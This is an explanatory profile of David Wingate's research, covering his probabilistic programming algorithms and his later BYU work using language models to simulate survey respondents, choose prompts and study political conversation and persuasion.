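# David Wingate: career and research, from probabilistic programming to language models

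## Training and early algorithms: Michigan, MIT and Analog Devices

David Wingate is a computer scientist at Brigham Young University (BYU), a Utah university owned by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. His early research was on algorithms for reasoning under uncertainty, especially probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. At BYU he turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He now uses them to study political opinion, persuasion and how commercial AI handles religion.

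### Degrees and posts

Wingate earned a bachelor's degree (2002) and a master's (2004) in computer science at BYU, then a doctorate at the University of Michigan (2008), according to BYU's *David Wingate*, a profile on the website of one of his research groups. From 2008 to 2010 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he divided his time between the Computational Cognitive Science group, in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. From 2010 to 2012 he was a research scientist in that department and in the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. He then worked until 2015 in the machine learning group of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, before returning to BYU.

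A second profile, *David Wingate* on the BYU computer science department's site, puts all of his time at MIT between 2008 and 2010. The longer dates look right, since Wingate still gave an MIT address in a 2011 paper with Goodman and colleagues, *Nonstandard Interpretations of Probabilistic Programs for Efficient Inference*. The department's page is headed "Professor", but the biographies in both profiles call him an associate professor. The heading may reflect a promotion after they were written. Neither profile dates his return to BYU, which was probably in 2015 or soon after.

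Before MIT, Wingate worked on systems that change over time. With Kevin Seppi of BYU, he looked for faster planning algorithms, which compute what action to take in each situation when the results of actions are uncertain. His Michigan thesis dealt with predictive representations of state. A system's state is whatever one needs to know about its past to predict its future. Models usually represent it with hidden variables. For example, a robot's software might store a probability for each place in a corridor where the robot could be. A predictive representation instead uses only predictions about future observations that a sensor can check, such as a 70% chance of meeting a wall after two steps forward. The software revises these probabilities after each action and observation.

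### A sampler for any programming language

A probabilistic program makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its possible runs. Such programs are easy to write, and a few lines with random draws can describe how a disease causes symptoms. The hard part is inference, which means working out which values of the unknown quantities are probable given the observations. A doctor sees the symptoms and wants to know the disease, so the computer has to reason backward through the program.

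Researchers had already built special languages for this purpose. One of them, Church, introduced the idea of writing such models in a fully general programming language, according to *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Borgström, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2015). In *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation*, Wingate, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2011) showed how to turn any existing language into a probabilistic one. A small compiler rewrites the source code, and the language's own tools handle everything else. They demonstrated the method with Bher, a compiled version of Church that avoids the overhead of the original interpreter, and with Stochastic Matlab.

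Their inference engine uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC sampler wanders through the possible answers, each step starting from the last, and over a long walk it should visit each answer in proportion to its probability. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the sampler proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it. The difficulty with programs is that one changed choice can send the run down a different path, where it needs random numbers that the old run never drew. Probabilistic Effects' *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, a set of notes on the 2011 paper, goes through the bookkeeping that deals with this:

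1. The compiler gives every random choice a name that depends on its position in the run.
2. On the first run, the program draws a value for each choice and stores it in a table under that name, along with the type of distribution, its parameters and the probability of the value.
3. The sampler picks one entry in the table and changes its value.
4. The program runs again. At each choice it looks up the name. If the table holds a value of the right type, the program reuses it; otherwise it draws a fresh one.
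5. The sampler compares the two runs and either keeps the new one or goes back to the old.

The notes give the example of a loop with 1,000 passes. Each pass draws a number between 0 and 1, then draws a second number from one of two distributions, depending on whether the first exceeds 0.5. A run therefore makes 2,000 random choices. If the sampler moves the first number in a pass across 0.5, the program makes one new draw from the other distribution and reuses the remaining 1,998 values, which restarting the run would discard.

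### The acceptance rule

The sampler accepts the new run with probability min(1, R), where

R = [p(new run) / p(old run)] × [q(old value) / q(new value)] × [N_old / N_new] × [p(stale) / p(fresh)]

Here p(run) is the probability of all the random choices in a run, multiplied by the probability of the observed data given those choices. q(new value) is the chance that the sampler, having picked this choice, proposes the new value, and q(old value) is the chance of the reverse proposal. N is the number of random choices in each run. Fresh values are the ones the program drew anew, and stale values are the ones the new run no longer uses. The first factor favours runs that explain the data. The others compensate for moves that are easier to make in one direction than the other.

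For example, suppose a program picks a coin that is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability, and three tosses all come up heads. A fair coin does this with probability 1/8 and a two-headed coin with probability 1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the coin is two-headed is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8), which is 8/9.

The program has one random choice, so N is the same for both runs and nothing becomes fresh or stale. If the sampler proposes a coin by drawing again from the original fifty-fifty distribution, R reduces to the ratio of the two likelihoods, as *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) explains. A move from fair to two-headed has R = 1 / (1/8) = 8, so the sampler always accepts it. A move the other way has R = 1/8, so the sampler accepts it one time in eight. Since the sampler proposes each coin half the time, it leaves "fair" with probability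 1/2 per step and "two-headed" with probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.

The walk settles where moves in both directions are equally frequent. Out of 9,000 steps, the 1,000 at "fair" produce about 500 moves to "two-headed", and the 8,000 at "two-headed" produce about 500 moves to "fair". So the sampler spends 8/9 of its time on "two-headed", which is the correct share. Without rejections, it would split its time evenly between the two.

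Replacing the two-headed coin with a bent one shows what the factor N_old / N_new does. The program draws the bent coin's chance of heads, b, uniformly between 0 and 1. A run with the fair coin still makes one random choice, the type of coin, while a run with the bent coin makes two. The average of b³ over all values of b is 1/4, so the correct probability of "bent" after three heads is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8), or 2/3. At "fair", the sampler always redraws the type of coin. At "bent", it redraws the type only half the time and otherwise redraws b, so it proposes leaving "bent" half as often as it proposes leaving "fair". The factor corrects for this and gives 2/3. Without it, the sampler would spend 4/5 of its time on "bent", with no sign of the error in its output.

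Later papers have rederived and refined the rule. *Automatic Alignment in Higher-Order Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2023) derives the ratio for what it calls lightweight MCMC, and for a variant that redraws only "aligned" choices. The number of aligned choices is the same in every possible run, so the count drops out of the formula. In the coin program, this variant would redraw the type of coin but never b, which would need separate treatment.

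### Kiselyov's criticism

Oleg Kiselyov, a programming-language researcher, objected to the technique of Wingate and his co-authors on a more basic level than the formula. His paper *Problems of the Lightweight Implementation of Probabilistic Programming* (2015) describes two problems with the technique. It uses simple examples to show that rewriting a program in ways that should preserve its meaning can "drastically alter the program behavior".

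Naming draws by position could be one cause of this. If both branches of an if-statement draw a number from the same distribution, a programmer might tidy the code by moving the draw above the if-statement. The program would still define the same distribution over results, but the sampler would now keep the number when it switches branches, whereas before it discarded the number because each branch's draw had its own name. With a correct acceptance rule, both samplers should eventually reach the same answer, though one may take far longer, and Kiselyov's word "drastically" suggests a worse problem than delay.

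An example from Borgström and colleagues shows that even a delay can be serious. They fit a straight line to four data points with a program written in two ways. One version makes two random draws for the line and one more for each data point, which decides whether the line passes close enough. The other makes only the two draws for the line and multiplies the probability of the run by a score for closeness. The sampler moves slowly on the six-draw version because it can accept a proposal only if all four extra numbers fall within small intervals at once, a condition the two-draw version doesn't impose. Their sampler differs from Wingate's, since it perturbs all the values in a run together, but the example shows that inference depends on how the programmer wrote the model.

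Kiselyov built an alternative language, Hakaru10, and presented it in *Probabilistic Programming Language and its Incremental Evaluation* (2016). In a message to a Haskell mailing list, *Probabilistic programming in Haskell with bali-phy* (2017), he wrote that Hakaru10 avoids problems "frequent in implementations of Wingate algorithms", so he blamed the implementations at least partly.

Borgström and colleagues proved that their own sampler for a Church-like language converges to the distribution the program defines. Earlier work by Hur and others had shown, for a simpler kind of language, that a sampler's acceptance ratio matched the textbook formula. That does not guarantee convergence, because a sampler with the right ratio can still fail to reach some of the possible runs. Borgström's team left Wingate's system of names to future work, citing the difficulties Kiselyov had found, so their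 proof supports the general approach but does not answer his objection.

People kept using the method anyway. As late as 2025, *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* aimed to make it faster by addressing its most obvious inefficiency, the need to rerun the whole program when one value changes. The technique divides the program into parts in advance and reruns only those the change affects. By the end of 2011, Wingate and colleagues had taken a similar approach, using tools from compiler design to extract information about a program's structure and build more efficient inference algorithms from it.

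### Variational inference and Analog Devices

By January 2013, when he was at Analog Devices, Wingate was also working on a way to replace the random walk with optimisation. Variational inference searches for a simple distribution that is as close as possible to the correct one. This usually requires a lot of algebra for each new model, which Wingate and Weber (2013) automated in *Automated Variational Inference in Probabilistic Programming*. Their method copies the program but gives each random choice its own adjustable parameters, θ, in place of its usual ones. The computer runs this copy many times and scores each run x by log[p(y|x) p(x) / p_θ(x)], where y is the observed data, p the original program and p_θ the copy. It then adjusts θ to make high-scoring runs more likely. The average score cannot exceed log p(y), and it approaches that limit as the copy's distribution approaches the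 correct one. For the fair or two-headed coin, θ is the probability of "two-headed". The average score peaks at θ = 8/9, where it equals log(9/16), the log probability of three heads.

With more than one random choice, the copy is usually only an approximation, because the parameters of one choice no longer depend on the values of the others. The method requires little work from the programmer because it needs only the probability of each random choice and the gradient of that probability, and never has to differentiate the ordinary code in between. Wingate and Weber tested three ways of estimating the direction in which to shift θ, on a topic model for documents and on the QMR-DT network. With the same number of samples, an estimator from reinforcement learning converged faster and with less noise than plain gradient descent, while a third estimator performed poorly and diverged on the topic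 model. These tests compare variants of their own approach. Wingate and Weber also state that the finished copy yields approximate samples with a fraction of the computation MCMC needs, but they give no measurements for this. Two years later, *Automatic Variational Inference in Stan* (2015) cited their paper as related work and brought automated variational inference to Stan, a probabilistic programming system that until then had relied on sampling.

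According to BYU, his main projects at Analog Devices were hardware-accelerated Bayesian inference and audio processing. Hardware acceleration means running a calculation on circuits suited to it instead of on a general-purpose processor. Bayesian inference is plausibly a good fit for this, since a sampler repeats much the same small calculation a huge number of times.

### From probabilistic programs to language models

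A language model is a system trained to give a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole passage:

p(text) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Wingate and Weber write the probability of a program's run in the same form, as a product over random choices that each depend on the earlier ones. A user can therefore do much of what Wingate had done with probabilistic programs by conditioning a language model on a prompt and sampling from the resulting distribution. A language model also resembles the models in his thesis because it describes its subject entirely through predictions of what comes next.

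A language model lacks an explicit model of causes. The coin program has a variable for the type of coin, so anyone can lower the prior probability of a two-headed coin from 1/2 to 1/1,000 and see the answer fall from 8/9 to just under 1%. A language model may well answer the same puzzle correctly, but nobody wrote a coin variable into it, and whatever serves that purpose is somewhere among its numerical weights. Conditioning is also more limited in a language model because the text follows the prompt, whereas a programmer can condition a probabilistic program on its last line and ask about its first.

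Joshua Tenenbaum, a professor in the MIT department where Wingate worked, wants to combine language models with probabilistic programming. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model turns a verbal description into a probabilistic program, which then does the inference. For example, given the results of some canoe races, the language model generates a program with variables for each athlete's strength and the effort in each race, and inference then estimates a particular athlete's strength. Tenenbaum reports that the prototype comes closer to people's judgments than a language model alone, though he calls the work preliminary.

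Commercial chatbots also go through alignment training, a later stage that shapes how a language model behaves and which values it expresses. This stage changes the model's probabilities, so a sample from a chatbot reflects its developer's decisions as well as the text from which the model first learned. A programmer can change an assumption in a probabilistic program by editing the line that contains it, but adjusting a language model changes a great many weights at once, so the developer has to test the model afterwards to find out which answers have changed.

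## Simulating survey respondents with a language model

Wingate's research group at BYU is the Perception, Control and Cognition lab. BYU lists the lab's subjects as deep learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic programming, language models and computational approaches to social behaviour. Wingate combined his work on language models and social behaviour in a collaboration with political scientists, who wanted to know whether a language model could answer a survey the way a particular group of people would.

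### The collaborators and their aims

Wingate described the project early on in *NSF MRI*, a proposal to the US National Science Foundation that cites download figures from October 2021. In it he asked for the LanguageLens, a computing system for training large language models. He argued that a model that responds to text as people do would let researchers test interventions without risk of harm. They could predict how hate communities would react to posts that encourage empathy, for instance, or use the model as a cheaper substitute for polls. He also wanted to trace biases to patterns of activity inside the model, which requires access to its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so BYU planned to train and publish models with EleutherAI, a non-profit whose largest model had 6 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. According to Wingate's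 BYU faculty profile, the wider aim is to address social problems such as racism, conspiracy thinking and political polarization.

The proposal had four other investigators. Nancy Fulda, a computer scientist, runs BYU's DRAGN Lab, which works on knowledge representation and language models. The other three were political scientists. Lisa Argyle combines political psychology with computational methods and has concentrated on generative AI since GPT-3 came out in 2020, according to Purdue University, where she now works. Joshua Gubler studies how to reduce prejudice, and Ethan Busby studies how democracies should respond to extremism. Two students also did much of the work. Christopher Rytting was a doctoral student, and The Daily Universe, BYU's student newspaper, described Taylor Sorensen as a computer science undergraduate.

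According to SAIL's *Ethan Busby*, Busby later co-founded the Social Science and AI Lab (SAIL), whose team includes Wingate, Argyle and Gubler. SAIL now focuses mainly on whether AI can help people take part in democratic life, but it also works on how to validate language models as research tools, a question the group raised in its first joint paper.

### One model, many groups

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2023) proposed that a language model contains many distributions of opinion, because it learns from text written by many kinds of people, and that the right prompt can select among them. The same model could then be biased for or against a party, depending on whom the prompt describes. Discussions of biased AI often treat bias instead as a single property of a model, a fixed lean in one direction. Wingate wrote the paper with Argyle, Busby, Fulda, Gubler and Rytting, and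 the group posted a preprint in 2022.

Their prompts use backstories, short first-person descriptions of real survey respondents. A backstory might state that the speaker is a 52-year-old white woman, a moderate and a weak Democrat who rarely attends church. The researchers add a survey question in the same voice, and GPT-3 continues the text. They do this once for every person in a real survey, and the resulting set of answers is a silicon sample.

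Whether a silicon sample is any use depends on what they call algorithmic fidelity: how closely the model's answers, given backstories, reproduce the patterns of opinion in the matching human groups. They set four criteria for it:

1. People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
2. People who read an answer can infer key facts about the backstory behind it (backward continuity).
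3. The answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
4. The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data (pattern correspondence).

The group set no numerical thresholds, since the appropriate statistics vary with the data. They asked instead for repeated support across measures, data sources and groups. This makes the criteria flexible, but researchers have to decide how large a mismatch counts as failure.

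### From backstories to a silicon sample

The quantity that GPT-3 has to get right is P(answer | backstory), the probability of an answer from someone with that backstory. The share of a whole population that would give the answer is then

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | backstory) × P(backstory),

with the sum running over all backstories. People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model's own P(backstory) is wrong for most purposes. The group replaces it with the backstories of n respondents from a representative survey and takes the average:

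P(answer) ≈ (1/n) × [P(answer | backstory₁) + … + P(answer | backstoryₙ)]

Suppose half of all voters attend church, and 70% of churchgoers and 30% of the rest vote Republican, for an overall Republican share of 50%. A model might have both percentages right but, without a backstory, write as a churchgoer only one time in five. Its Republican share would then be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30%, or 38%. Backstories from real people would bring it back to 50%. But if the model has 60% of churchgoers voting Republican, the silicon sample gives 45%. Adding more backstories won't help, because they correct only the mix of people, and getting each group's answers right depends on the model's fidelity.

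### Three tests of GPT-3

The first test used a survey in which Americans listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 produced corresponding lists from the respondents' backstories for $29. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to evaluate 7,675 lists from both sources. The evaluators judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans, a difference well within chance. They also rated the two sets as similar in content. For example, they found personality traits in 72.6% of the human lists and 66.8% of GPT-3's, and considered 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's extreme.

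Asking evaluators to guess the list-writer's party is a better test than asking whether a human wrote the list, because four plausible words from the wrong sort of person would still pass for human. Given three options, evaluators guessed the party correctly for 59.5% of human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance. So the backstories did shape GPT-3's words, though these carried somewhat less information about party than the words real people chose.

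The group's second test used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. The backstories covered up to ten characteristics, including race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker had voted for in that year's presidential election, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each major candidate's name. To compare individual votes, they counted a probability above 0.5 for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote.

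| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share, ANES | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Votes matched, all respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Votes matched, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Votes matched, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

"I was absolutely surprised to see how accurately it matched up," Wingate said in BYU's *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next election?* (2023). The 2020 result is notable because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The error in the overall share was also largest that year. Biden led by nearly 18 points among the ANES respondents and by less than 6 in the silicon sample, a 12-point difference that is large by polling standards.

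Much of GPT-3's success at predicting individual votes probably comes from the party label in the backstory. A rule that predicted every strong partisan would vote for their own party's candidate would also do very well. Among pure independents, where the label doesn't help, GPT-3's predictions for 2020 were little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group hard to predict.

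High agreement can also be misleading when nearly everyone in a group votes the same way. GPT-3 matched 97% of Black respondents' votes in 2012, but the tetrachoric correlation, which measures how well it separated the group's Republican voters from its Democratic ones, was 0.71. For white respondents, it matched 82% of votes, but the correlation was higher, at 0.87.

The third test covered more than votes. The researchers gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES, laid out as an interview, and had it answer the twelfth. They repeated this for different questions and measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The human and GPT-3 values differed by 0.026 on average, and pairs that were weakly associated in the human data were also weakly associated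 in GPT-3's.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned which attitudes tend to occur together. However, each GPT-3 pair combined one generated answer with one real answer from the prompt, so the test does not show that several generated answers for the same respondent would be consistent with each other. Accurate associations also don't guarantee accurate totals. In the voting test, the tetrachoric correlation between GPT-3's votes and the real ones was highest in 2020, at 0.94, but GPT-3 overstated the Republican share that year by six points.

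The group recommended silicon samples mainly for preparing research on people, such as trying out question wording or finding relationships worth testing. "It's about augmenting our ability rather than replacing it," Busby told BYU. Wingate, however, left open how far models could replace people in surveys. He said in The Daily Universe's *BYU study suggests AI can predict election outcomes* that the group was working hard to find out, and he thought models might help with taboo subjects such as racism. Models are also hardest to check on those subjects, because people may not answer honestly. Argyle doubted that major polling firms would switch to purely synthetic polls, and was unsure how GPT-3 would do outside national partisan politics.

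### Choosing a prompt without an answer key

The simulated answers depend on the prompt, and two prompts that mean the same to a person can produce quite different answers. Researchers usually choose a prompt by testing candidates on questions with known answers, but someone simulating a new survey has none. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022), by Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues including Rytting, Fulda and Wingate, presents a method for choosing a prompt without known answers.

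The researcher writes several templates, which are prompts with a gap for the input, and runs each on the same set of inputs. For each template, the method calculates the mutual information between the inputs X and the model's answers Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is the entropy of the model's answer distribution after averaging it over all inputs, and it is high when the model uses the whole range of answers. H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the answers to a single input, and it is low when the model is confident each time. With the best template by this measure, the model is confident about each input but gives different answers to different inputs.

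Suppose a yes-or-no task has two inputs. Under one template, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first input and 0.1 for the second. The average is 0.5, so H(Y) is 1 bit. H(Y|X) is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Under another template, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for both inputs. It is just as confident, but its answer carries no information about the input, so the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is also zero if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both inputs.

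A model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy only if the model tends to be right when it is confident. Sorensen and colleagues expected this of GPT-3 because it was trained on each text fewer than two times on average, and networks trained on the same data many times tend to become overconfident. They tested 20 templates on each of eight standard datasets. With the largest GPT-3, the method beat the average template on all eight datasets and picked the best one on three. On average, its choice closed 90% of the gap between the average template and the best.

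The method did badly on two datasets with smaller models, which scored near chance with every template, because it can't find a good prompt if none of the candidates is good. High mutual information can also come with low accuracy. If the template in the example led the model to swap "yes" and "no" consistently, every answer would be wrong and the mutual information would still be 0.53. To guard against a single misleading template, the researchers suggest averaging the answers from the top five. On seven of the eight datasets, this did at least as well as averaging all 20, with a quarter of the computation.

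A further problem with maximising mutual information is that, for surveys, it could favour templates that make the model overconfident. Confidence was desirable on the eight datasets because they had correct answers, but people with the same backstory disagree with each other. If 60% of a group supports a policy, a faithful model should put the probability of support at 0.6. A template that pushes it to 0.95 stereotypes the group by exaggerating how much its members agree.

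### Too little disagreement

Later critics found that simulated respondents disagree with each other too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt the personas of ANES respondents and rate how warmly they felt toward various social and political groups. ChatGPT's ratings were close to the human ones on average but varied less, and their relationships with personal characteristics often differed from those in the real survey.

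Low variation is a serious fault because researchers use the spread of answers to judge how sure they can be of a result. If simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, the margin of error will be half as wide as it should be, as though the survey had four times as many respondents.

Bisbee's team also found that small changes in wording altered the answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A researcher can solve the last problem by keeping a copy of a model with published weights and running it again, but this doesn't solve the other two.

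Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with American demographic groups on public opinion questions. The models matched some groups poorly, including widowed people and people over 65, and prompting a model to answer as a member of a group did not eliminate the mismatch. This is a problem for the silicon sample, because reweighting the backstories can't correct a model's errors about a group's opinions. The finding does not directly contradict *Out of One, Many*, which used richer backstories and mostly covered party politics. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, suggested that political surveys may be easier to simulate than behavioural experiments, because internet text contains many correlations between demographics and political views.

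### The effect of alignment training

Alignment training may explain part of the difference between the early and later results, since ChatGPT had gone through it and the original GPT-3 had not. Aher and colleagues used language models to simulate people estimating obscure quantities. With newer models, including GPT-4, most of the simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium. Earlier GPT models did not have this problem, so the researchers suspected that training models to be truthful had made them worse at imitating people who don't know things.

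Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested the idea more directly with five pairs of small open models, with one aligned model in each pair. They simulated groups of people who matched words with colours or judged which animals and politicians were most alike. Neither kind of model reached human levels of diversity, even with demographic personas in the prompt, and the aligned models were generally the less diverse of the two. Alignment training therefore appears to worsen an existing lack of diversity.

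Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ODYSSIM* that current language models are still too uniform and too agreeable to simulate people well, and they attribute this to training for helpfulness. They took a base model, which had not yet had this training, and trained it on 21.4 million human interactions. After further training on specific tasks, their model of only 8 billion parameters came first or joint first on 8 of 23 simulation tasks, more than any single frontier model. Most of these tasks involve conversation, role-play or reasoning about other people, so the result is only indirect evidence about surveys. One of their experiments supports the use of backstories. When they removed descriptions of the speaker and situation from a smaller model's training data, its perplexity on human text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose by 13%.

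Models have done better at predicting the results of experiments. An article from the Queensland University of Technology describes a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. This is compatible with the criticism above, since predicting which of two messages will persuade more people requires estimating an average difference well, not reproducing the variation among individuals. The article still warns against treating silicon samples as a direct substitute for people.

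The BYU group studied this issue in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025). Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, including Wingate, compared aligned and unaligned versions of several open models with each other and with human answers. They found that alignment changes both how well a model completes the task and the opinions it expresses, in ways that are partly predictable. They advise choosing a model separately for each project, because an unaligned model may be closer to the public's range of views but harder to keep to the format of a survey.

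*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), by Argyle, Busby, Gubler, Hepner, Lyman and Wingate, proposes guidelines for establishing that a model has succeeded or failed at a particular task, and for drawing inferences from the result. It is more cautious than *Out of One, Many*, which held that researchers could "confidently" use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses about US politics before testing them on people. The need for validation also limits the savings, since someone has to collect human data to check the model against. SAIL has since brought political scientists together to develop shared standards for validation and disclosure, through a working group in 2025 and a conference roundtable in 2026.

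Sorensen and Rytting applied the idea that one model contains many distributions to research on alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which they wrote with other researchers, distinguishes three things developers might want from a model that serves people with different values. The model could present the range of reasonable answers to a question, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a chosen population. Silicon sampling depends on the third ability, and the paper presents evidence that standard alignment training may reduce it.

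## Experiments on political conversation and persuasion

Starting in 2022, Wingate and his colleagues in political science ran experiments in which a language model reworded people's messages or argued with the people themselves. Measuring how a message affects people requires such experiments, since a silicon sample can only suggest how they might respond.

These experiments rely on random assignment. If people could choose whether to use a tool that makes their messages more polite, those who chose it would probably be politer to begin with, and their conversations might go better even if the tool did nothing. When chance decides who gets the tool, the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody thought to measure. The difference between their average outcomes is then an estimate of the tool's effect:

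effect ≈ average outcome with the tool − average outcome without it

### A chat assistant for arguments about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested a tool of this kind on 1,574 Americans in October 2022 (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). Christopher Bail, a sociologist at Duke University, joined the BYU group for the project, and a BYU undergraduate, Vin Howe, built the chat platform.

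Participants first said whether gun laws should be stricter, should be less strict or were about right. The platform paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who did not, then randomly assigned each pair to chat with or without the assistant. Only one partner in a pair could receive its suggestions. They appeared at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that, even if the message was already polite. Each time, GPT-3 produced three rewordings, and the person could send one, with or without edits, or keep the original.

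Here is an invented example. Someone is about to send "That's ridiculous. Background checks don't stop criminals." The assistant might offer:

- **Restating:** "You're saying background checks would keep guns away from dangerous people. I don't think they stop criminals."
- **Validating:** "I can see you care about keeping people safe. I just don't think background checks stop criminals."
- **Polite:** "I'm not sure I agree. As far as I can tell, background checks don't stop criminals."

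All three techniques keep the sender's position. The researchers took them from work on listening and conflict resolution, which suggests that people respond better to opponents who seem to understand them. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. An analysis of the texts found that the rewordings changed the tone of messages but not their topics.

### Better conversations, same opinions

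After the chat, participants rated the conversation on measures such as whether they had felt heard and understood. They also reported how much they respected opponents on gun policy in general, which the researchers call democratic reciprocity. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable chats without the assistant, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. The gain in reciprocity was about 6 points when the partner had received all four suggestions. The people who received the suggestions did not rate their conversations higher, but their reciprocity rose by a similar amount.

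The evidence that more suggestions work better is weaker than the rest, because Argyle and colleagues randomly assigned who had the assistant but not who kept talking. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length. The researchers compared these chats with control chats of the same length, which is fair only if the assistant didn't affect who stayed. If the suggestions had driven impatient people away, the remaining pairs would have been unusually patient and would have got on better for that reason. Several tests supported the researchers' assumption that this had not happened.

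Opinions on gun regulation moved slightly during the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. "That was intentional," Busby told Nautilus, explaining that the aim was to improve people's experience of disagreement. Busby also defended the size of the effects as comparable to those in other conversation experiments. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) later found a similar pattern in the United States and Britain, using a language model to vary the tone, justification and willingness to compromise in political texts. Together these features made high-quality replies 1.6 to 2 times as likely, but there was no sign that they changed political attitudes.

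The BYU and Duke team contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no remaining benefit from the chat assistant. They said this is usual for brief encounters between political opponents and that a lasting effect would need ongoing intervention. A messaging platform could provide that by building in the assistant, but people might then get used to validating phrases and stop believing them.

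A tool that rewrites political messages could also be used to manipulate people. The team responded that users could reject every suggestion and that their opinions did not shift. Wingate sharply distinguished chat assistance from persuasive AI in BYU News' *AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds*. That distinction depends on the tool's instructions, however, which are easy to change. For an experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o to suggest messages that firmly expressed the user's existing opinion, "even if it is divisive". Bail said in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that such tools need much more research before platforms release them.

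### Two theories of persuasion

In May 2024 the group had a language model try to change people's minds. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which tested two explanations of why some messages persuade better than others. One is that a message works better when it is tailored to the recipient, as when political campaigns microtarget voters. The other comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think actively about an argument.

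Human persuaders make these ideas hard to separate, since someone who tailors an argument or holds a conversation also brings a personality to it. GPT-4 could write a fresh argument for every participant in a consistent style. The researchers preregistered two experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and design in advance. One had 1,862 participants and dealt with immigration; the other had 1,819 and dealt with political topics in schools. Both assigned people at random to six conditions, with roughly 300 in each:

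| Condition | Format | Personal details in the prompt | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | One message | No | A strong general argument |
| Microtargeted message | One message | Yes | An argument tailored to the person |
| Direct persuasion | Six-turn chat | Yes | Arguments and replies |
| Motivational interview | Six-turn chat | Yes | Questions that draw out the person's own reasons to change |
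| Control message | One message | No | Board games |
| Control chat | Six-turn chat | No | Board games |

The personal details included age, religion, income and party, much like those in a backstory, but here GPT-4 used them to address the person rather than imitate that person. Participants who already had an opinion always received arguments for the opposing side. Participants answered the same three policy questions before and after.

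The persuasive conditions generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points more than the controls. The first three conditions in the table did about equally well, and the motivational interview was often the weakest, with no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The researchers had expected the motivational interview to do best and the generic message to do worst.

Becoming more moderate did not usually make people more respectful of their opponents. Reciprocity rose only in the chats about schools, perhaps because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of diversity in those chats, so respect was part of the message. In the gun experiment, respect had increased without any extra change in opinion. Reducing disagreement and improving how people treat each other may therefore need different methods.

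### Interpreting the null result

A null result means the data do not clearly distinguish a difference from zero. For example, if the microtargeted message moved people 0.3 points more than the generic one, with a standard error of 0.7 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.1 to 1.7 points. If the generic message moved people by 3 points, tailoring could have increased that effect by more than half or reduced it by more than a third.

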